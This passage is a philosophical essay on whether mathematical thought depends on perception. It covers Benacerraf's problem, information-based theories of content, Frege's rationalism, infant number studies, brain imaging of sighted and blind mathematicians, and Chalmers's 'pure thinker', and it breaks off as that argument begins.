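The sentence about cities and the sentence about perfect numbers appear to have the same form. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.) The first is true if at least three large cities stand in a certain relation to New York, so the second should be true if at least three perfect numbers, such as 28, 496 and 8,128, stand in a certain relation to 17. Benacerraf's first condition on any account of mathematical truth is that it respect this parallel. His second is that it allow people to know mathematical truths.

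These conditions are hard to satisfy together. If the sentence about numbers is about abstract objects, the parallel holds, but the causal account of knowledge that Benacerraf favored leaves no way to know anything about numbers. On that account, Hermione knows that she is holding a truffle partly because its being a truffle helps to cause her belief, and numbers cause nothing. If a mathematical sentence is instead true when it follows from certain axioms, people can gain knowledge by checking proofs, but then one has to explain why following from axioms amounts to being *true*. Benacerraf points out that somebody could also attach the word "true" to every formula containing an even number of horseshoes (a logical symbol for "if"), and this would not make the formulas true.

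Benacerraf also accepted a causal theory of reference, on which people can use a name to refer to a thing only if some causal chain links them to it. His problem therefore concerns content as well as knowledge, since a person who cannot refer to 17 cannot have any belief about it, even a false one. He thought Gödel had seen the need for a link between mathematicians and sets but had not described one.

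The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* reports that most critics reject the causal premise. The philosophers whose causal theories Benacerraf cited did not apply them to all knowledge, and such theories have trouble even with knowledge of the future, because future events cannot cause present beliefs. Page concludes that if a causal theory implies that nobody knows that 2 + 3 = 5, mathematical knowledge is not causal knowledge.

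David Lewis accounted for the difference by arguing that causal contact is useful because it makes beliefs depend on facts that could have been otherwise. If the dog had been silent, the listener would not have believed that it was barking. Mathematical facts could not have been otherwise, so causal contact has no such use in mathematics. This argument could also help McDowell, who needs a reason to require experience only where the facts could have been otherwise.

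But Lewis's point explains too little. Someone who guesses that 7,919 is prime has a belief that could not have been false, yet the guess is not knowledge. The flaw appears if we change the question but not the facts. Asked about 7,917, which is 3 times 2,639, the guesser might well have called that prime too, whereas someone with a sound method would not.

Hartry Field's version of Benacerraf's problem uses this kind of variation and makes no assumption about what knowledge is. He observes that, for nearly every mathematical sentence, if most mathematicians accept it, then it is true. Proof explains much of this success by tracing theorems back to axioms. But if numbers exist apart from us and affect nothing, we still lack an explanation of why mathematicians choose true axioms. Øystein Linnebo objects that some reliable correlations have non-causal explanations. He is right, but a philosopher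 who believes in numbers still has to find such an explanation.

Balaguer, in *A Platonist Epistemology*, offers a way to exempt mathematics by proposing that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. Mathematicians then only need to avoid contradiction, because any consistent set of axioms will be true of some objects. Field himself thought that trial and error could explain why accepted axioms are consistent. But on this view, two theories that seem to disagree may simply describe different objects. It is also harder to explain why a thought about 17 concerns the ordinary whole numbers rather than some unusual structure that fits everything the thinker has accepted so far.

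### Information and biological function

Other philosophers have tried to explain representation itself in natural terms, and the fact that mathematical truths could not have been false causes them a further problem. Fred Dretske's theory shows it most clearly. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines information by means of probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if:

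- the probability that *s* is *F*, given *r* and the receiver's background knowledge *k*, is 1; and
- the probability that *s* is *F*, given *k* alone, is less than 1.

For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank if its reading raises the probability of gas from less than 1 to exactly 1. Dretske requires a probability of 1 because information should not be lost when it is passed on. If each link in a chain left a small chance of error, the chances could add up until the last signal no longer carried the information the first one did.

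The standard rules of probability give a necessary truth a probability of 1 in all circumstances. Suppose that, before looking at the gauge, a driver's background knowledge makes it 0.9 probable that there is gas:

| Claim | Probability given *k* alone | Probability given the reading and *k* | Carried on the full definition? | Carried if the second condition is dropped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is gas in the tank | 0.9 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
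| 7 + 5 = 12 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 7,919 is prime | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |

On Dretske's full definition, then, no signal carries the information that 7 + 5 = 12. If the second condition is dropped, every signal carries it, including the reading on the fuel gauge. Both results are bad for a theory of mathematical thought, because Dretske takes knowledge to be belief produced by information. Nobody could know that 7 + 5 = 12 on the full definition, while a man who came to believe it by reading tea leaves would know it on the shortened one.

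The same problem arises for belief. Dretske holds that a brain state becomes a belief about something by acquiring, through learning, the role of carrying information about it. If no state can carry arithmetical information, no state can acquire that role. If every state carries all of it, the belief that 7 + 5 = 12 carries the same arithmetical information as the belief that 7,919 is prime. Mistakes in arithmetic are also hard to explain. A person can wrongly believe that a dog is nearby because the relevant brain state carried that information during learning and now occurs when there is no dog. But information has to be true, so no state ever carried the information that 7 + 5 = 13, yet people sometimes believe such things.

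Jaeger (2004) describes Dretske's theory as designed primarily for perceptual knowledge. The same problem arises in an earlier theory by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Carnap, which measures the information in a sentence by the possibilities it rules out. Logical truths rule out none, so they contain no information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, this is one of several consequences of the theory that many people have found counterintuitive.

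On Jerry Fodor's causal theory, a mental symbol means *horse*, roughly, if horses cause it and if anything else that causes it, such as a cow on a dark night, does so only because horses do. Seventeen horses can cause a symbol in this way, so the theory might explain how a symbol could mean a group of 17 things. It would need something more to explain how a symbol could mean the number 17, which can't cause one.

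Ruth Millikan's theory relies on biological function. Roughly, a signal represents the condition that must hold for the mechanism using the signal to succeed in the way that explains why such mechanisms survived. A honey bee's dance represents nectar in a certain place because other bees, guided by such dances, found food when nectar was there. Since this condition doesn't have to cause the signal, it matters less that numbers cause nothing. But the necessity of mathematical truths is still a problem, because 7 + 5 = 12 was true both when the bees found nectar and when they didn't, so this fact cannot have distinguished success from failure.

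### Can these theories be repaired?

One proposal replaces probabilities with a conditional. On this account, a signal carries the information that P if the signal would not have occurred had P been false. On the usual logic of such conditionals, any conditional that begins with an impossibility is true, so every signal again carries the information that 7 + 5 = 12. If the account excludes necessary truths, no signal carries that information. A more unusual logic might allow some conditionals about impossibilities to be false. But applying it would require saying what a calculator would display if 7 + 5 were 13, and it is unclear whether the calculator's circuits would work at all in that case.

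A neater idea is to vary the question, as in the case of the lucky guess. When a calculator displays "12", it carries the information that the sum entered comes to 12. That is a contingent fact, because the user could have entered a different sum, so it can satisfy Dretske's full definition. But it does so only for someone who doesn't know which sum was entered. If a user knows that it was 7 + 5, the probability that the sum entered comes to 12 was already 1, so the display gives them no arithmetical information, even though they are the user most likely to learn arithmetic from it.

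Dretske could respond by letting the background knowledge include only what the user has worked out, so that the answer to an unsolved sum has a probability below 1. This fits the way people ordinarily talk about learning something from a calculation, but it abandons the standard rules of probability. Dretske also wanted to use information to explain how minds arise, so he cannot leave the user's knowledge unexplained. He proposes to trace that knowledge back to information received earlier. In arithmetic, this would require earlier signals that carried arithmetical information, which his definition rules out.

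The most promising repair is to assign content to the parts of a thought and let the whole inherit its content from them. The beliefs that 7 + 5 = 12 and that 7,919 is prime then differ because they have different parts, and someone can combine familiar parts into the false belief that 7 + 5 = 13. A defender of this repair must still explain what gives "7" and "+" their content. If it comes from groups of seven things that people have counted, then mathematical content depends on perception and is not exempt. If it comes from the rules a thinker follows when adding, then the theory uses Carnap's approach for this part of thought, and MacFarlane can again ask why it should not do so everywhere. Burge's example of the two women is then the best reason to stop at mathematics.

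### Frege's answer, and how well it holds up

Burge (1992), in *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, finds a different kind of answer in Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic. He attributes to Frege the view that numbers exist outside space and time, cause nothing and do not depend on human thought. Frege thought that mathematicians discover what is already there, just as a geographer who draws a boundary around the North Sea and names it does not create the water. Burge asks how anyone could know what such things are like through reason alone. He deliberately leaves causation out of the question, since he sees no reason to distrust mathematical knowledge merely because its objects have no causal or perceptual connection with us.

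According to Frege, judging has the function of reaching truth, so the laws of logic, which hold of everything, prescribe how anyone who judges ought to think. He also holds that anything that thinks must accept the simplest of these laws, at least implicitly. Someone who seriously and persistently rejected the law that everything is identical with itself would gradually stop making judgments at all. Accepting such laws is therefore part of what it is to have a mind that reasons. People who understand them are entitled to believe them without any signal passing between the laws and the thinker.

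This differs from the view that logic depends on how people think. Frege holds that minds depend on logic, because any possible mind must answer to its laws, which would hold even if there were no minds. If he is right, Gödel's special faculty is unnecessary. Reasons can also come from understanding, which contradicts McDowell's assumption that only experience makes judgment responsible to its subject matter.

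A natural objection is that human beings might be unable to doubt a law that is false. Frege himself said that our inability to reject a law is no ground for its truth. His reply has to be that the inability comes from the nature of judgment, not from human psychology. This reply is persuasive for the law of identity, because it is hard even to state a doubt about that law without relying on it. It is much weaker for less basic principles, since people who disagree about them still seem to judge perfectly well.

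Frege also argued that even sense perception involves a non-causal grasp of thoughts, and that causal contact therefore cannot be the standard for all knowledge. Burge could not rely on this argument in his later work, because Frege assumed that objective perception requires belief, which Burge came to deny.

This answer may not cover all of mathematics. Frege himself excluded geometry, whose axioms he thought people know through an imaginative or broadly perceptual capacity. The answer works better for simple sums. "There are exactly two moons" means that there is a moon and another moon, and that every moon is one or the other, so the sentence doesn't name a number. Similarly, one can restate 7 + 5 = 12 as a law of logic: if exactly seven things are *F*, exactly five are *G* and nothing is both, then exactly twelve are *F* or *G*. Anyone who can reason with "every", "not" and "the same"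 has the abilities needed to understand this, whatever their senses are like.

But that law is not about the number 12 and would hold even if there were no numbers. The claim that there are infinitely many primes requires infinitely many numbers, and such laws do not guarantee them. Frege added an axiom about collections to obtain them. It says that the *F*s and the *G*s form the same collection exactly when every *F* is a *G* and every *G* is an *F*. The axiom implies that every condition determines a collection. In 1902 Russell showed him that this leads to a contradiction, because the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it was not.

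Frege understood his axiom as well as anyone did, but it was false. A rationalist can point out, as Frege did afterwards, that it had never been as evident as his other axioms. The episode doesn't show that understanding never warrants belief, any more than illusions show that vision never does. Still, Frege explained why understanding should lead to truth by saying that nobody can think without accepting the most basic laws, and people plainly can think without accepting that there are infinitely many things. Burge says only that Frege's line of thought may be worth developing, and the step from logic to the existence of numbers needs the most development.

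## Can perception account for human mathematical thought?

People can judge roughly how many birds are in a flock without counting them, and infants and many animals can make similar estimates. Psychologists attribute this ability to the approximate number system, whose estimates become less precise as the number of items grows. A perception-first theory of mathematics can start with these estimates, because they come from the senses and appear to be about numbers.

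How much a theorist can conclude from this depends on the role perception is supposed to play. Perception *causes* mathematical thought if experiences, such as listening to a teacher, are among the events that lead people to it. It *scaffolds* such thought if learners use perceptual abilities to construct number concepts that can later work without those abilities. It *constitutes* such thought if a thought about 17 would not be about 17 without some perceptual ingredient, either in the thought itself or in the thinker's past. The mathematical exemption is a denial only of the claim about constitution. Most of the psychological evidence concerns causes and scaffolding but is easy to mistake for evidence about constitution.

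### Estimating without counting

Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, tested children far too young to count. They showed 16 infants a series of cards, with 8 dots for some infants and 16 dots for others, until the infants lost interest. The researchers then alternated between the two numbers. The infants looked at the new number for 6.2 seconds on average and at the old one for 4.7 seconds, and 12 of the 16 infants looked longer at the new one. Another 16 infants, tested with 8 and 12 dots, looked about equally long at both.

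A card with more dots usually has more ink, and ink might be all that an infant notices. So in the first phase Xu and Spelke used smaller dots on the 16-dot cards, which made the total dot area about the same for both numbers. In the second phase they made every dot the same size and both kinds of card equally crowded. An infant who noticed only ink or crowding would have had no reason to prefer the new number.

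A difference of a second and a half among 16 infants isn't much evidence by itself, but later studies fit the pattern. According to Hyde and Spelke (2010), newborns need one group to be three times as large as the other to tell them apart, six-month-olds need it to be twice as large, and nine-month-olds need it to be only one and a half times as large. Xu and Arriaga (2007), in *Number discrimination in 10-month-old infants*, found that ten-month-olds could tell 8 from 12 but not 8 from 10.

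The ratio matters because the error grows with the number. In the usual model, which Kanjlia (2018) describes in the dissertation *Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking in blindness*, a group of a given size produces slightly different internal responses on different occasions. The responses center on the true number, and their spread widens in proportion to it. If the standard deviation is 15 percent of the number, which is plausible for an adult, the chance of correctly picking the larger group, *b*, over the smaller, *a*, is Φ((*b* − *a*) / 0.15√(*a*² + *b*²)), where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a value.

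| Groups | Chance of picking the larger |
|---|---|
| 8 and 16 | 99.9% |
| 50 and 100 | 99.9% |
| 8 and 12 | 97% |
| 8 and 9 | 71% |
| 99 and 100 | 52% |

The groups in the last two rows differ by only one item in 100, which is very small compared with a spread of 15. Clarke and Beck point out in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers* (2021) that no ratio marks a sharp limit, so people might distinguish even 999 from 1,000 over enough trials. On the table's assumptions, a person would have to compare 99 with 100 about 2,800 times before the results differed clearly from guessing. In any single comparison, though, the person has practically no idea which group is larger.

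This imprecision is a serious limitation for arithmetic, where neighboring numbers often have quite different properties. For example, 97 is prime and 98 is not. A system that responds in nearly the same way to 97 things and to 98 can't be what makes someone's belief a belief about 97 rather than 98.

### Do these estimates represent numbers at all?

Clarke and Beck argue that the approximate number system represents numbers in the ordinary sense, though imprecisely. On the standard view, perception attributes properties to things, as when someone sees an apple as red. They suggest that someone might likewise see the apples on a table as about seven in number. They don't claim that anyone perceives the number seven by itself.

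Some of their evidence comes from experiments across senses. After hearing a series of sounds, newborns respond differently to a picture depending on whether the number of things in it matches the number of sounds. Preschoolers can compare dots with tones about as well as dots with dots. Pictures and tones don't have duration or surface area in common, so the children seem to be comparing quantity.

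In another experiment, thin lines joined pairs of dots into dumbbells. Adults then judged that there were fewer things, although the dots were still there. A small break in each line greatly reduced the effect, though it barely changed the amount of ink. Clarke and Beck take this to show that the system is sensitive to what counts as one thing. Frege had noticed that number, unlike weight, depends on this. The same pile of cards is one deck, four suits and 52 cards, but it weighs the same however we divide it. Burge calls this dependence the "second-order character" of number.

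They contrast these results with an experiment in which elephants smelled two covered buckets of sunflower seeds and usually chose the one with more seeds. The elephants might have been estimating a number, but they might also have been following the stronger smell. The strength of a smell has no second-order character, since it doesn't depend on what counts as one thing.

Some psychologists doubt that people in the human studies are responding to number either. People's estimates shift with the size and spacing of the dots, and an experimenter who holds one of these constant has to let another vary. Clarke and Beck reply that judgments of duration also shift with the size of the object shown, and nobody concludes that people can't perceive duration. They add that critics need a single account of which cues people use across all these experiments, not a new mixture for each result. This seems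 right, although it is a judgment about the best explanation and not a proof.

Rafael Núñez, a cognitive scientist, has a different objection. According to Clarke and Beck, he thinks that having a concept of eight requires treating eight as categorically different from seven, not just as often different. He uses "quantical" for the cruder ability to treat them as often different. Clarke and Beck answer that imprecise representation is still representation, since someone who thinks a man is as heavy as a football player is thinking about his weight. But this establishes only that the estimates could be about numbers, and Núñez's standard still seems reasonable for the *concept* of eight.

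Burge, another critic, proposed in *Origins of Objectivity* that animals and infants represent "pure magnitudes", a category from ancient Greek mathematics that covers both lengths and numbers without distinguishing them. Clarke and Beck object that pure magnitudes leave out the second-order character that the dumbbell experiment revealed. *The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes* (2021) argues, in reply to Clarke and Beck's own view, that a sensory relation to the *objects* in a group, taken together, explains as much as a sensory relation to a number does.

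Much of this dispute matters less to a perception-first theorist than it seems to, because even if Clarke and Beck are right, the ability to think of exactly 97 remains unexplained. If they are right, people have something like a perceptual constancy for quantity, since their estimates stay fairly stable when the size, the spacing or even the sense involved changes. Approximate quantity would then meet Burge's threshold. But Clarke and Beck explicitly do not claim that children build exact number concepts out of these estimates, and they mention reasons to doubt it. They think the estimates and the concepts refer to the same things in different ways, as a dial and a digital display both give the time.

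### Acquaintance with small numbers

People can perceive the exact number of things in a group when the group is very small. Marcus Giaquinto, a philosopher of mathematics, argued in *Knowing Numbers* (2001) that people are acquainted with small numbers because they experience instances of them. He takes a cardinal number to be a property of a set. If someone can get to know the color red by seeing red things, perhaps they can get to know the number three by seeing trios, without a description such as "the number after two".

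This is an attractive account of three, and it fits Burge's reliance on subitizing very small groups. It's less convincing for seven. Someone who glances at seven apples would often make the same estimate for six or eight, so the experience doesn't acquaint them with seven in particular. Arranging the apples as a row of three and a row of four would help, but then the person knows seven by description, as the sum of three and four.

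Xu and Spelke's results suggest that infants may use different abilities for small and large numbers. Infants can often tell two things from three at an age when they can't tell 8 from 12, although the ratio is the same. Xu and Spelke speculate that infants keep track of each member of a small group as an individual, but represent a large group as a whole with an approximate size. If so, infants who respond to three things may be representing "this, this and this" without representing the number three.

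### Learning to count

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard University, gives the best-known account of how children get beyond these abilities. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argues that the approximate number system is not powerful enough to represent the whole numbers. She begins with the system for tracking a few individuals, and adds the distinctions that language makes between one thing and several. Children then pass through these stages:

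1. At about two, a child can recite "one, two, three, four" but treats the list more or less as a rhyme. Asked for two toys, the child grabs a handful.
2. Some months later, the child reliably gives one toy when asked for one, but still grabs a handful for every other number.
3. Over the next year or so, the child learns "two", then "three" and sometimes "four", one word at a time. Carey suggests that the child remembers a small model group for each word, and applies the word to any group that matches the model one for one.
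4. At about three and a half, the child notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one thing to the group. The child concludes that this holds for later words too, and can now count out six or seven toys on request.

Carey calls this process bootstrapping. The list of words initially has no numerical meaning, but its fixed order gives the child a structure to interpret. The interpretation goes beyond anything the tracking system or the approximate number system could represent. Some of this fits a perception-first theory, because children see the toys and hear the words. But Carey regards the innate starting points as already conceptual, and she does not propose that number concepts are copies of perceptions.

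Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected in 2006 that the fourth stage assumes what it should explain. A community could have number words that run from "one" to "ten" and then start again, so that "three" applies to groups of 3, 13, 23 and so on. A child there who has learned the first few words has had the same experiences as an English-speaking child, and could notice the same pattern, that the next word in the list means one more thing. To arrive at the ordinary numbers, the English-speaking child has to assume that the list never starts again. But anyone who already understands that each number has a next one, and that the series never returns to an earlier number, has most of the concept of a whole number.

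Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence replied that every inference from examples faces this difficulty. A person who has seen many green emeralds could infer that emeralds are green until next year and blue afterwards, but we don't conclude that nobody can learn what color emeralds are. Children might favor the straightforward continuation over the circular one without having thought about either.

This reply is a better defense of the idea that children *learn* the numbers than of a perception-first theory. If the child's experience fits two number systems equally well and a built-in preference selects one, then something that didn't come from experience helps determine which numbers the child thinks about. A perception-first theorist could say that the preference is only a cause, like a good memory, but it seems to do more, because a child with the opposite preference would mean something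 else by "three".

The timing also suggests that children's understanding of number is not complete at the fourth stage. Pierina Cheung, Miriam Rubenson and David Barner reported in 2017 that children only understand that *every* number has a successor years after they learn to count. A four-year-old who correctly counts out seven blocks may have no view about whether numbers go on forever.

Clarke and Beck cite studies of communities whose languages lack exact number words, where adults have the approximate number system but no precise number concepts. These adults see and hear as well as anyone else. The communities also differ from others in schooling and trade, so it's hard to isolate the effect of the words. Still, the studies make it unlikely that normal perception is enough for thoughts about exactly 17.

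### No largest prime

Euclid proved that there is no largest prime. His proof is short enough to work as a test for theories about where mathematical thought comes from:

1. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1.
2. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it.
3. Every whole number greater than 1 has at least one prime divisor.
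4. So there is a prime that is not on the list.

For example, multiplying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 together and adding 1 gives 30,031, which equals 59 × 509, and neither of these primes was on the list. If there were a largest prime, we could in principle list all the primes up to it, and Euclid's proof would then give us a prime that isn't on the list.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou offered one of the most developed perception-based theories in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999). On his account, the brain stores traces of seeing, hearing, moving and introspecting, and to have a concept is to be able to partly re-enact these experiences. Thinking about chairs involves simulating what it is like to see and sit on one. He explains "not" in the same way. A person simulates a situation, compares it with what they perceive, and finds that the two don't match.

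His theory accounts well for parts of Euclid's proof. A number greater than one is prime if that many blocks can't be arranged into a rectangle with at least two rows and two columns. Someone can imagine trying this with seven blocks and always having some left over. The second step is also easy to picture, as blocks that fill complete rows of three, plus one more.

Simulation has trouble representing "any finite list", because whatever a person simulates will contain particular blocks or a blurry heap, and the proof has to hold for every list. Barsalou could say that the thinker uses the imagined blocks to stand for any number of blocks, as a geometer uses one drawn triangle to stand for all triangles. Many people probably do follow the proof this way. But then the generality comes from how the thinker uses the image, including which features they ignore, so two people could have the same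 image while only one of them understood the proof.

Barsalou might answer that people are aware of using the image in this way, and that traces of this awareness are part of the concept. But if awareness of one's own thinking counts as perception, the theory no longer requires sight, touch or any other sense directed at the world, so it would be compatible with the mathematical exemption.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends a similar view in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002). He holds that concepts are stored perceptual representations or combinations of them, and he adapts Dretske's idea that what a representation is about depends on what reliably causes it. Since numbers cause nothing, Prinz, like Dretske, has trouble explaining how a representation could be about a number. Prinz can also appeal to words, which people hear, see and silently rehearse. A mathematician's belief that there is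 no largest prime might then consist partly in being ready to assert that sentence and go through the proof.

Words help people think about things they can't picture. But hearing a sentence gives someone only its sound, which is why a person can hear a foreign language clearly and not understand it. If a mathematician's sentence is about primes because of how she reasons with it, then perceiving the words is just how she keeps track of her reasoning.

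In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and Núñez argue that people understand arithmetic through metaphors based on bodily experience, such as collecting objects, building things out of parts, measuring with a stick and walking along a path. For example, people understand adding as putting two collections together. Lakoff and Núñez explain infinity with the Basic Metaphor of Infinity, in which people think of an endless process as though it had a final result. On this account, the set of all whole numbers is the "result" of counting forever.

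Lakoff and Núñez's metaphor explains how someone might think of all the primes as one infinite collection, but not why there are infinitely many. People run out of things to add to collections, and every path they have walked came to an end. To use the metaphor, a person has to keep the fact that one more block fits on the pile and ignore the fact that the supply of blocks is finite. The metaphor doesn't determine which fact to keep, so the person must already have some idea of what numbers are like. Lakoff and Núñez could reply that culture and teaching guide the choice. That plausibly explains how people came to share the idea, but not how perception supplied it.

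Charles Parsons's account is better suited to the test, although he does not claim that all mathematical thought comes from perception. His strings of strokes, such as "///", have the same structure as the whole numbers. He calls them "quasi-concrete" because they are abstract but have instances that people can perceive.

Parsons tries to answer the worry that nobody can see every string. He suggests that to know any string can be extended, a person only needs to imagine a string of unspecified length and see that there is room for one more stroke beside it, whatever the structure of the part already there. This is more persuasive than an appeal to imagining longer and longer strings, although one might ask whether the person *sees* that the structure makes no difference or understands it.

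Multiplication can work in a similar way. To multiply /// by //, replace each stroke in the first string with a copy of the second. Euclid's proof needs more than this, because it multiplies together a list of primes that can be of any length, which means repeating the replacement any number of times. The products quickly become too large for anyone to take in as rows of strokes. The product of the 25 primes below 100 has 37 digits. Parsons himself doubted that intuition extends as far as raising one number to the power of another, which is repeated multiplication, and if it doesn't, it doesn't extend to Euclid's proof either.

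In 1988, Jeff Paris, Alex Wilkie and Alan Woods proved the theorem without the full power of exponentiation, but their proof still requires more than multiplication. Like Euclid's third step, it also relies on a form of mathematical induction, the principle that if something is true of the first number, and is true of the next number whenever it is true of one, then it is true of every number. Parsons does not think people know induction by intuition.

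A more modest perception-first theory avoids these problems. On this theory, perception supplies the idea of a collection having a certain number of members, and logical notions such as "every", "not" and "if" supply the rest of the content of mathematical thought. Euclid's proof is compatible with this. But the theory has to treat logical notions as an exception to the rule that content comes from perception. It also needs some ground for holding that there are infinitely many numbers, since people perceive only finite collections and logic alone doesn't guarantee it. Someone who accepts both the exception and this further ground has given up much of what made the theory an alternative to the exemption.

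### Mathematicians in the scanner

Brain imaging is another way to look for perception in mathematical thought. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities scholars of equal academic standing. They used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity.

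The participants listened to 72 statements from algebra, analysis, topology and geometry and 18 statements about nature and history. After each one, they had four seconds to decide whether it was true, false or meaningless. One mathematical statement was that a finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant. The mathematicians were right about 63 percent of the mathematical statements and 65 percent of the others. The humanities scholars scored 64 percent on nature and history, but only 37 percent on mathematics, where guessing would have given them 33 percent.

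While the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity increased on both sides of the brain in parts of the parietal lobe (near the top and back of the head), the lower temporal lobe and the frontal lobe. This happened for all four branches of mathematics, but not when they thought about nature and history. The same areas were active when participants solved simple subtractions such as 7 − 2 or looked at numerals. When Amalric and Dehaene left out the few statements that referred indirectly to numbers, the results hardly changed.

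Language areas were active while people listened to the statements, but mathematical reflection did not engage them as one might expect if it consisted of manipulating sentences. Amalric and Dehaene also mention patients who have lost most of their language through brain damage but can still understand numbers and even do algebra. These patients may still have needed language to learn algebra. If Carey is right that the list of number words is essential to learning exact numbers, language may be a clear example of scaffolding, which learners need at first and can later do without.

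Amalric and Dehaene take their results to show that higher mathematics and basic number sense have common roots. One reason for caution is that the same brain areas contribute to many difficult tasks, although in this experiment even the easiest mathematical statements produced more activity than the hardest general ones. Daniel Ansari, a neuroscientist whom Scientific American interviewed for *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, observed that the study leaves open whether learning arithmetic lays the foundation for higher mathematics or becoming an expert changes how people do arithmetic. Following people as they learn advanced mathematics could help decide between these.

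If the common-roots interpretation is correct, it would be good evidence that mathematicians build on an ability that infants use on dots and tones. But two thoughts can involve the same few millimeters of brain tissue without having related contents, and the location of activity doesn't show what enables a thought to be about compact groups. Similarly, a computer could use one circuit to process both images and financial accounts without the accounts being about the images.

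### Mathematics without sight

People who have never seen can do mathematics, so vision isn't essential to mathematical thought. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight in his first year, became the Lucasian professor of mathematics at Cambridge in the eighteenth century, a post that Isaac Newton had held. It was less clear whether blind mathematicians do mathematics in the same way as sighted ones or have found another way to do it that compensates for their lack of sight.

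Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, repeated the experiment with three blind mathematicians.

| Participants | Lost sight | Mathematical statements correct | Other statements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gradually, between ages 3 and 10 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| B | At age 11 | 78.6% | 73.3% |
| C | Blind from birth | 44.4% | 64.3% |
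| 15 sighted mathematicians | — | 63% | 65% |

Participants A and B showed brain activity in much the same areas as the sighted group. C had a doctorate on lambda calculus (a formal system for describing functions) but less mathematical training than the other two. C found the statements hard and showed little activity in those areas. In a second experiment with easier statements, such as the formula for (*a* + *b*)², the blind and sighted groups both averaged 78.6 percent, and C's brain activity resembled that of the others.

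Amalric and colleagues conclude that the brain's usual network for advanced mathematics can develop without visual experience. Only C had no visual experience, since A and B had learned to count and seen many shapes before they lost their sight. For mathematics beyond arithmetic, the conclusion is therefore based on one person and fairly elementary statements.

The evidence for arithmetic is stronger. In *Absence of visual experience modifies the neural basis of numerical thinking*, Kanjlia, Lane and colleagues (2016) scanned 17 adults blind from birth and 19 blindfolded sighted adults. Participants listened to pairs of equations, such as 7 − 2 = *x* and 6 − 1 = *x*, and decided whether *x* had the same value in both. The two groups performed about equally well, and arithmetic engaged the same frontal and parietal areas in both. Kanjlia's dissertation also reports that, in a task that used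 sounds, congenitally blind people estimated quantities as precisely as sighted people. So even the approximate number system doesn't need vision to develop normally.

One difference in both studies was that blind participants also showed activity at the back of the brain, in areas that process vision in sighted people. Amalric and colleagues consider three explanations. The participants might have been forming mental images, or the brain might have adapted map-like visual areas for imagining shapes, or it might have recruited unused tissue for reasoning of all kinds. They say they can't choose between these from their data. Kanjlia found no such number-related activity in people who had lost their sight as adults, which suggests that the change has to happen early in life.

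In the experiment with easier statements, C described vivid mental imagery for trigonometry and geometry. He has never seen anything, so the imagery must have come from something other than sight. Blind people can still touch, hear and move. A blind child can count on their fingers, feel the corners of a block, walk the sides of a room and hear a clock strike three. Parsons's strokes could just as well be raised lines under a fingertip. All the participants in these studies had the kinds of experience on which a perception-first theorist would want to base arithmetic, so the studies refute a theory based on vision but not one based on the senses in general.

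### Causing, scaffolding and constituting

Nobody in this debate doubts that perception is a cause of human mathematical thought. The evidence that it scaffolds mathematical learning is good in some areas and mixed in others. Children learn the first few number words by applying them to groups small enough to track, and this seems to be an important step even if Carey is wrong about the next step. The role of the approximate number system is less certain. Amalric and Dehaene cite studies in which children with a more precise number sense later did better in school mathematics, but they also cite evidence that mathematical education sharpens the number sense, so a correlation could arise either way. The correlation is also compatible with Clarke and Beck's view that exact concepts don't grow out of approximate ones.

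None of these studies supports the claim that perception constitutes mathematical thought. A study of people who can perceive probably could not support it, because an ability that everyone has used in learning will look the same whether it was essential or just convenient. The most informative cases are those in which one way of learning is unavailable. Blind people do the same arithmetic as sighted people, with the same precision and largely the same brain areas. Vision is therefore one way to learn about numbers and does not constitute thoughts about them.

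Sight and touch have little in common as experiences, so if either is enough for learning about the number three, what matters is presumably something that both provide. The most likely candidate is structure, meaning separate items that a learner can match with one another and put in order. Blocks, taps on the hand and strokes of a bell all have this structure. A perception-first theorist can still insist that some sense or other is necessary, but then has to explain why the structure must reach the thinker through a sense. Neither the experiments nor the theories tested on Euclid's proof explain this.

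## Could a thinker without senses think about numbers rather than numerals?

Everyone who has ever done arithmetic has had at least one working sense, so studies of people can't show whether a thinker with no senses could do it. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, instead imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or imagery. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the published version of his January 2023 address to the American Philosophical Association, he argues that such a being could judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

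If Chalmers is right, arithmetic doesn't require perception. But an opponent might accept that a being without senses manipulates symbols in an orderly way and still doubt that it is thinking about numbers. Its thoughts may be about numerals (the signs for numbers) or about nothing.

### The argument for pure thinkers

Chalmers argues against the claim that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. He defines sensing broadly, to include input from outside, sensory experience, picture-like representation, and awareness of one's own body. This makes the claim easier to defend, because a counterexample has to be a thinker that lacks all of these.

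The nearest historical example is the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. He imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers points out that the man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he can see and feel but isn't doing so. Chalmers knows of no real pure thinker, and thinks a human born without any working senses would very probably never learn to think. His claim is about what is possible for any thinker. Thomas Aquinas held that human thought depends on the senses, but that angels can think without them.

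The argument has three premises:

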